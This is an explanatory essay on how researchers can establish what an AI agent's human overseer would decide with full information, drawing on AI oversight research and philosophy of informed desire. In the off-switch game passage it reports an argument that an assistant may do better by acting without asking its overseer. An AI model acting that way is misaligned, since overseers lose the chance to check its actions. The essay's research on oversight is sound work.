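# How to establish what an overseer would have decided with full information

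## Why a deference query needs a reference judgment

An AI agent carries out tasks by acting, for example by editing files or sending messages, and some of those actions are hard to undo. A common safeguard is for the agent to stop and ask a person when it is unsure. In a *deference query*, the AI system explains the case to its *overseer*, the person whose decision it must follow, and asks them to decide. This safeguard protects people only if the overseer decides well, and the overseer often knows less about the case than the agent does, because the agent has read the files and the overseer has read only a paragraph about them. To find out whether that paragraph was good enough, researchers have to compare the overseer's decision with the one the same person would have made knowing everything relevant.

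In a hypothetical case, a small medical clinic uses an agent to maintain its computers. The agent asks the office manager whether it may delete an old backup store before midnight, when the storage contract renews for another year. Nearly all the store's folders duplicate files on the clinic's current system. But one folder, with a meaningless name, holds the only copy of patient records that the clinic must keep by law, from a practice it took over. The agent has compared the files and found no duplicate of that folder, but it doesn't know about the takeover. The manager remembers the takeover and knows the rule about keeping records, but has never opened the store. Neither of them alone has the information needed to avoid deleting the records by mistake.

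### Agents that ask for help

Much of the theory of asking for help assumes that the human's answer is good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can let a *mentor*, a person (or a policy known to be safe), choose an action for it. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It keeps the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a fixed share, say 95%, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case value across them. Before acting, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the plan's worst-case value by a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses.

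Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking shrinks to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of disaster. This guarantee does not cover actions the mentor selects, even disastrous ones.

The exception matters more for the clinic than for the agent in the proof. Cohen and Hutter discuss other schemes, in which a mentor watches and steps in, and warn that the mentor "may not recognize action sequences which lead to critical failure", even if the mentor would never cause those failures when acting alone. A deference query has the same weakness. The office manager would have been a safe mentor when acting alone, because the manager would never have looked for an old backup store to wipe. Now the manager has to judge someone else's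 plan, which takes a different skill.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved a related result for settings where some errors can't be undone. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too unlike those it has already seen, and the mentor shows what they would do. Over time, the number of questions per step and the agent's regret per step both become negligible. But regret here means the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's, so an agent that faithfully copies a mistaken mentor has zero regret, and nothing in the set-up checks the mentor's own decisions. Plaut and colleagues also list total observability as a limit of their model, since it assumes that nothing about the current situation is hidden.

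*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and studies an AI assistant and a human who want the same thing but see different facts. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code fits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Running the wrong code is worth -5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine, and -1 on version 2.0. Doing nothing is worth 0.

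If the assistant always asks and explains nothing, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and defers only about the newer code. So a well-meaning assistant can have good reason not to defer to a perfectly rational human who lacks a fact. A one-line explanation of which version the code fits would give the user both facts. They would then approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the human at no loss. However, their human is perfectly rational and understands every message. A real office manager might not, so their understanding needs to be tested.

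### Scoring a decision

Write *e* for the explanation and D(e) for the decision the overseer makes after reading it. The *informed decision* is the one this overseer would make if fully informed. Nobody can observe it directly, and philosophers dispute whether "fully informed" picks out a single answer at all. Researchers therefore record a label to stand in for it, the *reference judgment*, R. The score of a way of explaining is the share of test cases in which the overseer's decision matches the label:

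score = (number of cases in which D(e) = R) ÷ (number of cases)

Suppose managers match the reference judgment, R, in 70 of 100 cases after reading one style of explanation and in 82 of 100 after reading another. The second style is better by 12 percentage points, provided R is right. The test also needs a round with no explanation, to show how many cases the managers would have got right anyway. It must include cases in which R is "approve", because otherwise a manager who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

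All of this rests on R, and there are cheaper candidates for it than an informed decision. None of them works.

### Satisfaction, agreement and outcomes

The easiest alternative to a reference judgment is to ask overseers whether the explanation helped. But in two experiments in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), people's trust in an AI system and their liking for it did not predict how well they performed on actual decisions. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered alone, then with an AI prediction, then with an explanation added. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 48.8% at the end, but the improvement came from the prediction. The explanation added no measurable gain, even though confidence went up. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), confidence rose after every style of AI advice, including the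 styles that did not make people more accurate.

One reason is that an explanation may replace checking, as it seems to have done in a study of hospital scheduling. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) broadly welcomed explanations, but these had no significant effect on how often they accepted the AI's advice. Eye tracking showed their attention moving from the shift plan they were deciding about to the explanation. An office manager could likewise be very satisfied after reading a clear paragraph instead of the file list.

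Agreement with the AI is an even worse candidate. The agent asks because it is unsure, so its own leaning can hardly serve as the reference. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model appeared to increase reliance on the AI's predictions without improving average accuracy.

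*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight. It compares raters working alone with raters who had AI help, using the most common answer among three raters. In one form of help, the model listed up to three candidate answers with short reasons. On questions the model itself got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. In another form, the model split the question into subtasks and usually filled in the answers. Accuracy on the questions the model got wrong was then 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. Overall accuracy changed little (62.5% alone, 61.7% and 64.5% with help) because raters with help did better on questions the model got right.

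In one task, which resembles the clinic's, raters judged whether an agent's plan was safe. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not fully explain the drops. But if they had scored raters by agreement with the model, each extra error on a two-answer question that the model also got wrong would have counted as an improvement. They could detect the drops in accuracy because their labels came from sources other than the model. They used only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or curated answer keys.

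The remaining option is the eventual outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion but reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision. Suppose the manager approves the deletion and no patient or inspector ever asks for the lost records. No harm resulted, but the manager would still have refused had they known what was in the folder. Outcomes also give evidence only about the option chosen, so if the manager refuses, nobody learns what deletion would have led to.

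Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a further problem in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital about an agent called Arthur and a human called Hugh. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0. Arthur then crosses despite the 1% risk of disaster, because crossing has a 99% chance of earning the top rating. Christiano proposes that Hugh instead give the top rating to the action that was best given what Arthur could know beforehand, and penalize a wrong crossing much more than needless caution. The match score above also needs unequal penalties, since it counts a destroyed archive and an unnecessary storage fee as one mismatch each.

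### Approval after long consideration

Philosophers judged choices by what a fully informed person would want long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the same essay, Christiano applies a version of it to the individual actions of an AI system, as an alternative to systems that pursue goals of their own. He notes that it is closely related to what Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", which means describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. For each action open to it, an *approval-directed* agent, Arthur, estimates the rating its overseer, Hugh, would give "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can be imagined spending far longer on each decision than would be practical. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh,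 even if Arthur already predicts him correctly. That consultation is a deference query. Because the real Hugh answers in a hurry, the natural standard for his answer is the judgment he would reach after thinking at length.

This definition leaves much open for experimenters, though. The more concrete version in the Arbital essay has Hugh understand the current situation and take a few hours over his answer. Elsewhere the essay sets a different standard, allowing him very long periods, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. With hindsight, Hugh knows whether the bridge fell, so the problem with outcomes returns. "Understood the current situation" is vaguer still, and the clinic example depends entirely on whether it includes the contents of every folder or only what the agent has noticed about them. Long thought might also change Hugh. Christiano worries that someone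 who reflected for a very long time could come to care less about the real world, or conclude that they live in a simulation, so he prefers a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. He calls the details illustrative at best.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) restates the standard as human feedback that is as good as if the human understood all the reasons an AI system had for producing its output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. This specifies what the human must know, namely the system's own reasons, but it also requires unlimited time, which no experiment can supply. Even an approximation can be prohibitively expensive. In the paper's example, the output is a legal contract of several thousand pages, and expert lawyers would need so long to check it that labelling a single case would be too expensive.

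### Three ways to build a reference

Researchers can approximate the informed decision in three ways. An *extended judge* is the overseer, or someone like the overseer, with ample time and all the materials. An *expert panel* consists of several specialists whose opinions the researchers combine into one label. A *hidden-fact task* is a test case in which the experimenters know a decisive fact and control who sees it.

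For the clinic, the extended judge would be the same office manager, given the full contents of the store and a week to think instead of a midnight deadline. The panel might consist of a specialist in medical records law, a storage engineer and a doctor. For a hidden-fact task, the experimenters would build a mock store, plant the folder themselves, and decide whether the manager's explanation mentions it. These three methods can produce different labels. After a week with the files, the manager might prefer to keep the whole store and pay for another year, to be safe. The panel might say to copy the one folder elsewhere and delete the rest. The experimenters know only that deleting everything destroys the sole copy, so their label rules out that answer but does not distinguish between the other two answers. A manager who replies "leave it all alone" would then match the extended judge, miss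 the panel's label, and pass the hidden-fact task. The manager might also spend the week on the files, never open the oddly named folder, and approve the deletion, which would make the extended judge's label wrong.

Errors in a reference can be biased or random. *Bias* is error in one direction. A panel of records lawyers who see the lawsuits but never the storage bills may favour keeping everything, and adding more lawyers with the same bias will not correct it. *Random error* goes in both directions. A tired judge may refuse one deletion they would approve when fresh, and approve another they would refuse. Asking more judges, or asking the same judge again, reduces this error. Random error in R mostly makes good and bad explanations harder to tell apart, whereas bias can reverse their order. An explanation that exaggerates the legal danger of every deletion could outscore an accurate one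 when measured against the lawyers' labels, because it frightens managers into the answer the panel favours.

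## What it means for the overseer to be fully informed

The three methods can disagree about the clinic's backup store even when nobody makes a mistake, because a reference can be meant to give different things. It can be meant to give the correct answer to a question of fact or law, the decision an expert would make in the overseer's place, or the decision this particular overseer would make if informed. These are easy to confuse because they coincide on easy cases.

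Changing one detail produces three different answers, none of which rests on a false belief. Suppose the law requires the clinic to keep the old practice's records for ten years, and that period ended last month. The agent asks whether it may delete the store. The legally correct answer is yes. A specialist in medical records, deciding for the clinic, would know this but still copy the one folder to a cheap disk before deleting the rest, because former patients sometimes sue late. The office manager, knowing everything the specialist knows, would renew the contract and leave the store alone. The manager would do this because the clinic can afford another year and the manager once promised the retiring doctor to keep the archive intact until the doctor had gone through it.

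A deference query calls for the manager's answer, and the specialist has no special knowledge of what the promise is worth. If researchers scored the manager against the specialist's label, an explanation that informed the manager perfectly would count as a failure. The legal answer is only one of the things the manager needs to know.

### Facts, values and ability

A decision depends on what the person believes, what they value (including how much risk they will bear), and how well they reason from one to the other. Full information should replace the manager's beliefs with the truth. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations* (2026), which argues against copying people's preferences wholesale, considers asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. It calls this a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because people's existing beliefs can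 distort their answers and because accuracy still depends on preference when it should depend on reality. For the clinic, the facts in the reference therefore have to come from the store itself, since the manager's guess about how they would react to a surprise is a poor substitute.

Full information should, however, leave the manager's basic values unchanged, though it will change many of the manager's other wants. The manager first wants the store deleted, but only to save the fee without breaking the law. In the original case, where the law still protects the folder's contents, the manager no longer wants to delete the store after learning what the folder holds, but still wants to save the fee and obey the law.

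In a comment on an essay by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer crazy88 and a co-author, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes what an AI system could do with a model that separates a person's values from their beliefs. A system that predicts human choices accurately will predict that someone who mistakes bleach for water will drink it. If its model of the person keeps their ultimate values separate from their beliefs, the system can replace those beliefs with its own, better ones and run the model again. It will then predict that the person refuses the bleach. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, so the separation is harder than the example suggests.

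The overseer may also have no settled standard before the agent informs them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels, with no obvious rule for which level counts, and that they form some of these preferences during the interaction. A manager who has never considered what an intact archive is worth may form a view while reading the agent's paragraph. A researcher who treats that view as the manager's own standard can't tell whether the agent informed the manager or talked them into it. Recording the manager's priorities before they read the paragraph would help, although a list of priorities rarely covers every case.

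Tolerance of risk is one of the overseer's values. Suppose renewal costs $600, and deletion carries a 1-in-200 chance of a claim for $60,000. The average loss from deletion is $300, so a manager who decides by average loss would delete, but one whose clinic would not survive a $60,000 loss would pay for renewal. Full information may correct the manager's estimate of 1 in 200, but it should not change the manager's tolerance of risk. The information must also be limited to what someone could have found out at the time, because hindsight would remove the uncertainty that makes risk tolerance relevant.

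Ability is the hardest of the three to specify. If researchers imagine the manager with unlimited powers of reasoning, the reference describes a far cleverer person who shares the manager's values. If they take the manager exactly as they are at a quarter to midnight, the reference includes mistakes that the manager would reject the next morning. A reasonable compromise is to imagine the manager rested, unhurried and free to ask questions. Researchers can also give the manager some conclusions as facts. For example, they can tell a manager who might miscount the ten years the date on which they ended. Errors that remain after such help reflect an ability gap.

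### The fully informed self

Philosophers developed the idea of a fully informed self to explain what is good for a person, since people often want things that would harm them. John Stuart Mill proposed that if someone who knows two options fully prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. In 1979, Richard Brandt built a similar theory of "rational desire".

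Later critics mostly address Peter Railton's version, from the 1986 article *Moral Realism*. It imagines, for an actual person A, a counterpart A+ who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A+ also has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and never errs in choosing means to an end. A+ then considers what they would want to want if they were in A's place. Whatever satisfies those wants is good for A.

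Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would help and how little Lonnie would enjoy them, so he would want Lonnie to want the fluids. Railton stresses that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus has this wish. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus has the wish.

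The philosopher David Enoch has questioned why anyone should prefer informed desires to actual ones. As Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Enoch compares informing a person to putting fresh batteries in a watch. Fresh batteries help because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could never make the watch wrong. Enoch concludes that people who think desires create value have no good reason to improve the desires first. Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate grasp of what each option would be like, and that a desire formed with that grasp has a better claim to authority.

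A deference query contains both kinds of question. The manager can be wrong about what the folder holds, just as someone can be wrong about the time. But how much an intact archive is worth to the manager may depend entirely on the manager's own attitudes. Sobel's reply gives a reason to inform the manager in both cases, and it suggests including whatever shows the manager what each option would involve.

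### Choosing and advising

Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two have different needs. For instance, A+ already has full information and so has no use for more. The essay by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person would already know the time and not need to look it up, but would advise the actual person to do so.

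A fully informed overseer would often choose one thing for themselves and advise the actual overseer to do another. If an agent sends a vague paragraph about the backup store, the manager's best reply may be "send me the list of folders first". An informed manager would recommend that reply to the actual manager but would never choose it themselves, because they would already know what the folders are. A reference that recorded only the informed manager's own choice would therefore mark the reply as an error. Skill can create the same difference, since someone with complete knowledge of the storage system might copy the folder personally but advise the actual manager to have the agent do it.

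When the actual manager and the fully informed manager have the same final options and the same skills, the informed manager would usually choose the same option they would advise the actual manager to take. Researchers can therefore label the final decision by what the informed manager would choose. They can judge requests for more information separately, by whether the actual manager had enough information to decide.

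### Objections to the ideal adviser

In 1994 Sobel published four objections to full-information theories, which crazy88 and the co-author describe. Two of them assume that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An adviser who lived the possible lives one after another would therefore see each in light of the earlier ones, and the order could affect the verdict. Sobel argues that the most plausible remedy is amnesia, where the adviser forgets each life before beginning the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser may still misjudge it, and the procedure might drive the adviser mad.

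Sobel's other two objections don't depend on amnesia. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so each person has many informed selves, whose advice may conflict. The second is that an adviser accustomed to perfection might conclude that the actual person, being limited, would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati, in a 1995 article that Kurt Norlin (1995) reviewed, starts from the premise that whatever is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. To understand every option fully, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack, and acquiring them may change what the adviser cares about. The actual person may then be indifferent to what the adviser wants. For example, suppose someone without empathy freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser must empathise with the friends to understand how they feel, but the actual person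 may see no reason to follow an empathetic adviser. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality from which to prefer either.

Critics have attacked this argument at different steps. Alexander Sarch (2010) rejects the premise about caring because he finds that none of five arguments Rosati gives for it succeeds. Rosati also claims that full-information accounts tie people to their current motives, and so cannot deal with the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already among their motives. Norlin makes a more useful point for building a reference, which is that Rosati's arguments apply when "full information" means everything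 there is to know about the options. Rosati might accept the account if the term means everything the person is capable of knowing, or something similar.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks what an informed self could reasonably advise. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. Their informed self would want them to lose the desire to drink it. But if the desire vanished for no reason the drinker could see, the change would be a baffling break in their thinking, which a reasonable adviser would not normally want. Shemmer therefore limits the adviser to recommending desires that the person could rationally adopt on learning of the advice. That requires a justification that the person, or someone they have reason to trust, could in principle understand.

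The advice about petrol passes because evidence could show what is in the glass, but advice about ice cream may fail. Suppose the person has only eaten chocolate ice cream, and their informed self has tried vanilla and loves it. That experience gives the person no reason to want vanilla unless it serves some aim they already have or should have. Even if the informed self reports a delight the person already seeks, nobody can check that the two feelings are the same. The informed self's tastes will also keep changing, so advice that depends on them would never settle. The remaining advice combines the person's current stable aims with information that is publicly available, at least in principle. Shemmer regards this restriction as a problem for a theory of well-being, because it leaves out things people can discover only by experience, such as that they would have enjoyed a drama more than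 the action film they chose.

### From whole lives to one decision

Much of the difficulty comes from comparing whole lives. The office manager only needs to know what deletion would destroy, and can learn that without living through it. Sobel's premises about experience therefore matter little here, and neither amnesia nor madness is a concern. A manager who has learned what is in a folder is also unlikely to conclude that their uninformed self would be better off dead. Informed versions of the same person can still disagree, though the problem is smaller. Researchers can exclude the manager ten years later by specifying the manager on the evening of the query, but the same person may still decide differently on Monday and on Thursday.

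Rosati's worry also applies here, in a milder form. While reading the folder, the manager may find letters from patients they remember and begin to care about the archive for its own sake. Railton anticipated that giving someone information may alter the psychology one is trying to measure, and called for a "perturbation theory" to deal with this. Shemmer's restriction provides a rough test. If the letters show that a patient still needs the file for treatment, the manager has learned something relevant to an aim they already had. If the handwriting made them sentimental, they have changed, and the reference should not depend on that change. Many real cases will be less clear.

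Shemmer's restriction applies in full. It helps here because a good explanation could lead the overseer to a reference built from the overseer's current aims and public information. No explanation could do this if the reference required an experience that nobody could convey.

For the same reason, a more recent objection mostly doesn't apply to a reference judgment. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that an informed David would want to go. If observers can't tell, Zhuang argues, the theory becomes circular. If they infer it from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present attitudes, which Railton wanted to avoid. If they infer it from a love of music that David would acquire once informed,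 the actual David has no reason to care. A reference judgment can depend on the overseer's present attitudes, because it is meant to reflect what this overseer values.

The essay by crazy88 makes a distinction that bears on all these objections. A theory that defines what is good for a person must give a plausible answer in every case, while a method for finding out what they value only needs to be reasonably accurate. A reference judgment is part of such a method, so researchers can drop a test case if it is hopelessly unclear what an informed manager would decide. They should report how many cases they dropped, since those may be the ones where overseers most need help.

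### The facts that could change the decision

To be fully informed, the manager needs to know only the facts that could change the decision. No manager could know every fact related to even a small decision, since the backup store may hold millions of files, each with a size and a date.

This differs from the principle of "informed oversight" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, under which the overseer knows everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorses that output. The principle is meant to rule out misalignment, in which a system produces bad outputs for reasons of its own. It covers much that would make no difference to the clinic and leaves out anything the system didn't know. The paper accepts that the principle would not prevent accidental harm caused by such gaps. For example, if an unopened letter on the manager's desk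 forbids the clinic to destroy any records, the manager could learn everything the agent knew and still make the wrong decision.

The condition can be stated exactly. Let F be all the facts about the case that someone could establish at the time of the decision, and let S be the facts the overseer knows. Write d(S) for the decision the overseer would make knowing S, keeping their values, ability and options fixed. Then S is *sufficient* if

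d(S ∪ T) = d(S) for every T ⊆ F

In words, no further true fact or combination of true facts would change the decision. Because T can be the whole of F, d(S) = d(F). This means that an overseer with sufficient information already makes the decision they would make knowing everything.

Facts that don't change a decision separately can change it together. Suppose the manager learns only that one oddly named folder has no duplicate. They may take it for leftover junk and approve the deletion. If they learn only that the folder holds the old practice's records, they may assume that the clinic's current system has a copy, as it does of almost everything else, and also approve. If they learn both facts, they refuse. Researchers who checked the facts one at a time would miss this combined effect. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) studies the same pattern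 in probability models, and calls a conclusion only weakly independent of a set of facts when no single fact changes it but several together do.

Work on explaining the decisions of computer classifiers uses a stricter condition. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a "sufficient reason" as a minimal property of a case that can trigger the decision. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) explains that the decision would then stand however everything else about the case changed. Applied to the manager, this condition would require that the remaining facts could not change the manager's mind however they turned out, while the definition above requires only that they would not do so as they actually are.

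Under the stricter condition, refusing the deletion at the clinic is easier to justify than approving it. "This folder is the only copy of records you must keep" is enough reason to refuse deleting everything, whatever the other folders contain. Approval is justified only if every folder is safe to lose, so an honest explanation in favour of deletion has to cover them all. A decision can also have several sufficient reasons. The unopened letter would justify refusal on its own, so two explanations could both be sufficient without sharing any facts. Researchers should therefore be wary of grading explanations against one fixed list of facts.

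Short of certainty, sufficiency comes in degrees. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes the *same-decision probability*, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2012 as a way to decide when to stop gathering evidence. It is the probability that the current decision would survive learning some further facts:

same-decision probability = sum of P(x | S) over every outcome x for which d(S, x) = d(S)

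Here x is a possible result of looking further, and P(x | S) is its probability given what the overseer knows. Suppose the manager approves a deletion whenever they are at least 95% sure that nothing important will be lost. They know that one folder has no duplicate but think it is 96% likely to be junk, so they approve its deletion. If they opened the folder, there would be a 96% chance that they would still approve and a 4% chance that they would find patient records and refuse, so the same-decision probability is 0.96. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* shows that, for a yes-or-no decision that goes to the more probable answer, the same-decision probability equals 1 exactly when the decision is independent of the unobserved facts.

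A busy manager might stop looking for more facts at a same-decision probability of 0.96, although this measure ignores how serious a wrong decision would be, such as one that loses patient records. Researchers building a reference have less excuse to stop there, because they can open the folder. They still can't test every possible combination of facts, so when they call a set of facts sufficient, they are predicting that nobody will find another fact that changes the decision. That prediction is safer if people with different expertise have searched for such a fact and failed to find one.

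### When the order of the facts matters

Writing the overseer's decision as d(S) assumes that it depends on which facts they know, not on the order in which they learned them. Railton relies on a similar assumption. He hopes to build a complete change of belief out of many small ones, each with a predictable effect on desire. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the final result, which he admits is "a big 'if'".

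Suppose the manager needs to learn three facts: what the folder holds, what renewal costs, and how reliable a copy would be. The manager could learn them in six different orders. Suppose that after four of these orders the manager would renew the whole store, and after the other two would copy the folder and delete the rest. If researchers record only the most common decision, the label is "renew". A manager who copies the folder then gets the same score as one who destroys the records, even though a third of the orders lead a fully informed manager to copy the folder and none lead to deleting everything.

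The reference should instead keep both answers, either as a set of acceptable decisions or as a distribution. A set suits a manager who, having seen everything, regards renewing and copying as equally good, so either answer earns full marks. Railton allows for such ties, saying that several equal-best options would make a person's good "just pluralistic". A distribution, here two-thirds "renew" and one-third "copy", suits a manager who would be firmly convinced that one answer was better, with the order of the facts determining which one. Researchers can't observe this distribution directly in one person, who cannot unlearn the facts and start again, so they would have to estimate it from similar people who receive the facts in different orders.

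A distribution of decisions also needs a different score. Suppose informed managers divide two to one in favour of renewing. An explanation that leads every manager to renew matches a decision drawn from this reference two-thirds of the time on average. An explanation that leaves managers divided exactly as informed managers are matches only 5/9 of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). The match score is therefore higher for the explanation that pushes everyone towards the more common answer. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two distributions directly, for instance by adding up the absolute differences between the shares and halving the total. The explanation that preserves the division is then at distance 0 from the reference, and the one that leads everyone to renew is at distance 1/3.

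Some order effects are only interference, and preserving them would be a mistake. Sobel describes a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the testers vary the order of the flavours so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first. The manager might likewise have forgotten the renewal fee by the time they read about the copy. Showing the manager all the facts side by side and letting them reconsider should remove this interference. If the answers then agree, a single label is enough. If they don't, the manager may have had no settled preference before learning the facts, as *Constructive Alignment* would suggest.

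The essay by crazy88 considers combining such conflicting answers in a kind of parliament, where simulated versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade. An AI system that has to act may need such a procedure, since it can't both renew the contract and let it lapse. A reference used for testing can leave the disagreement unresolved and still be strict where the answers agree. In the clinic example, no order of the facts leads the manager to delete everything, so an explanation that leads to that decision fails on all of these scores.

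## Asking the same overseer again with unlimited time and materials

The most literal way to find out what the office manager would have decided with full information is to let them answer the agent's query in the ordinary way, then supply all the materials and ask again. The main advantage of this method is that it keeps the manager's own values. An extended judge who is the manager already knows about the promise to the retiring doctor and how much it matters, while a panel of specialists would have to be told about the promise and guess its importance.

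The main difficulty is that one person can't decide the same case both informed and uninformed without the first decision affecting the second. If the manager studies the store first, they can't forget it before reading the agent's paragraph. They therefore have to make the uninformed decision first, which means they have already taken a position by the time they open the files.

People tend to defend positions they have taken. Mullainathan and Washington (2006), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, found evidence that voting for a candidate makes people think better of that candidate. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. It is less unpleasant to decide that a candidate isn't so bad than to accept that one supported a poor candidate. A manager who has approved the deletion has a similar motive to conclude that the oddly named folder is junk.

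The overseer has also already read the agent's explanation, which is what the researchers are testing. If the explanation called the folder "leftover data", the overseer may expect to find leftover data and read the files that way. The explanation can then influence the reference decision it is tested against, which makes agreement look better than it should. This is called *incorporation bias*.

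### Re-asking one person or comparing two groups

Random assignment avoids both problems. Researchers recruit many managers of similar clinics and randomly split them into two groups. One group decides after reading the agent's paragraph, while the other gets all the materials and never sees the paragraph. Each manager decides only once, so no earlier decision can affect a later one. But the researchers learn only what share of each group approved the deletion, not what any one manager would have done in the other group.

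This limits what they can calculate. Let p be the share who approve after reading the paragraph, and q the share who approve with full information. The match score requires both decisions from each manager, and here each has made only one, so the two shares can only place the score within limits:

|p + q − 1| ≤ match score ≤ 1 − |p − q|

Suppose 70% of managers approve in each group. The match score could then be anything from 40% to 100%. It would be 100% if every manager would have decided the same way with or without the full materials, and 40% if the paragraph led 30% to approve wrongly and another 30% to refuse wrongly. The range is much narrower when informed managers nearly all agree. If 5% of informed managers and 30% of those who read the paragraph approve, the score must lie between 65% and 75%.

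A group-level reference is therefore good enough for the original clinic case, in which the law protects the records and almost any informed manager would refuse. It is a poor guide in the version where the legal period has expired and the decision depends on a promise that the other managers did not make. Researchers could recruit managers with similar priorities, but a closer match leaves fewer people to recruit.

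The two designs can also be combined. Suppose half the managers read the paragraph, decide, and then receive the full materials, while the other half receive the full materials straight away. If 30% of the re-asked managers approve at the end, compared with 20% of the others, the paragraph and the earlier decision have together raised approvals by 10 percentage points. This comparison measures how far re-asking distorts the reference, but it doesn't show which managers' labels are wrong. It also needs large groups, because with 100 managers in each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten.

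### Voters who read the full briefing

Political scientists have tried re-asking in practice. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) proposed judging voters by whether they choose the candidate they would have chosen with full information. This "correct vote" is essentially an informed decision. It depends on the voter's own values, so two people can vote for opposing candidates and both be correct.

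To measure it, Redlawsk and Lau built a mock presidential election on a computer, which they describe in *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (2005). Each participant registered with a party and voted in its primary, and in most of the experiments also voted in a general election. Six candidates ran in the primaries, two or four of them from the participant's own party. According to an account from Rutgers, where Lau taught, the researchers assembled the fictional candidates from the traits and policies of real politicians.

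Headings scrolled down the screen, and participants clicked on a heading to read the full item. There were 45 items about each candidate, plus 74 endorsements and poll results. An item that scrolled past might never return, and political advertisements took over the screen at regular intervals. The primary campaign lasted about 20 minutes and the general election campaign about 12, so nobody could read everything. Across four experiments, 595 people voted in the primary. All were eligible American voters who were not attending college, and most took part on behalf of a voluntary organisation, which received $20 for each of them.

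In some of these elections, the researchers then gave voters complete information about two candidates, the one they had chosen and one other. In primaries with four candidates, the computer picked the other candidate to have views that closely resembled those of the chosen one, which made the comparison demanding. Voters read a briefing book on each candidate and said whether they would keep their vote. The researchers encouraged them to change their minds without embarrassment if the new information gave them reason to.

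*An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) reports that about two-thirds of voters kept their vote after reading the full briefing. The Rutgers account gives the figure as about 70%. On either figure, roughly three in ten would have changed their vote.

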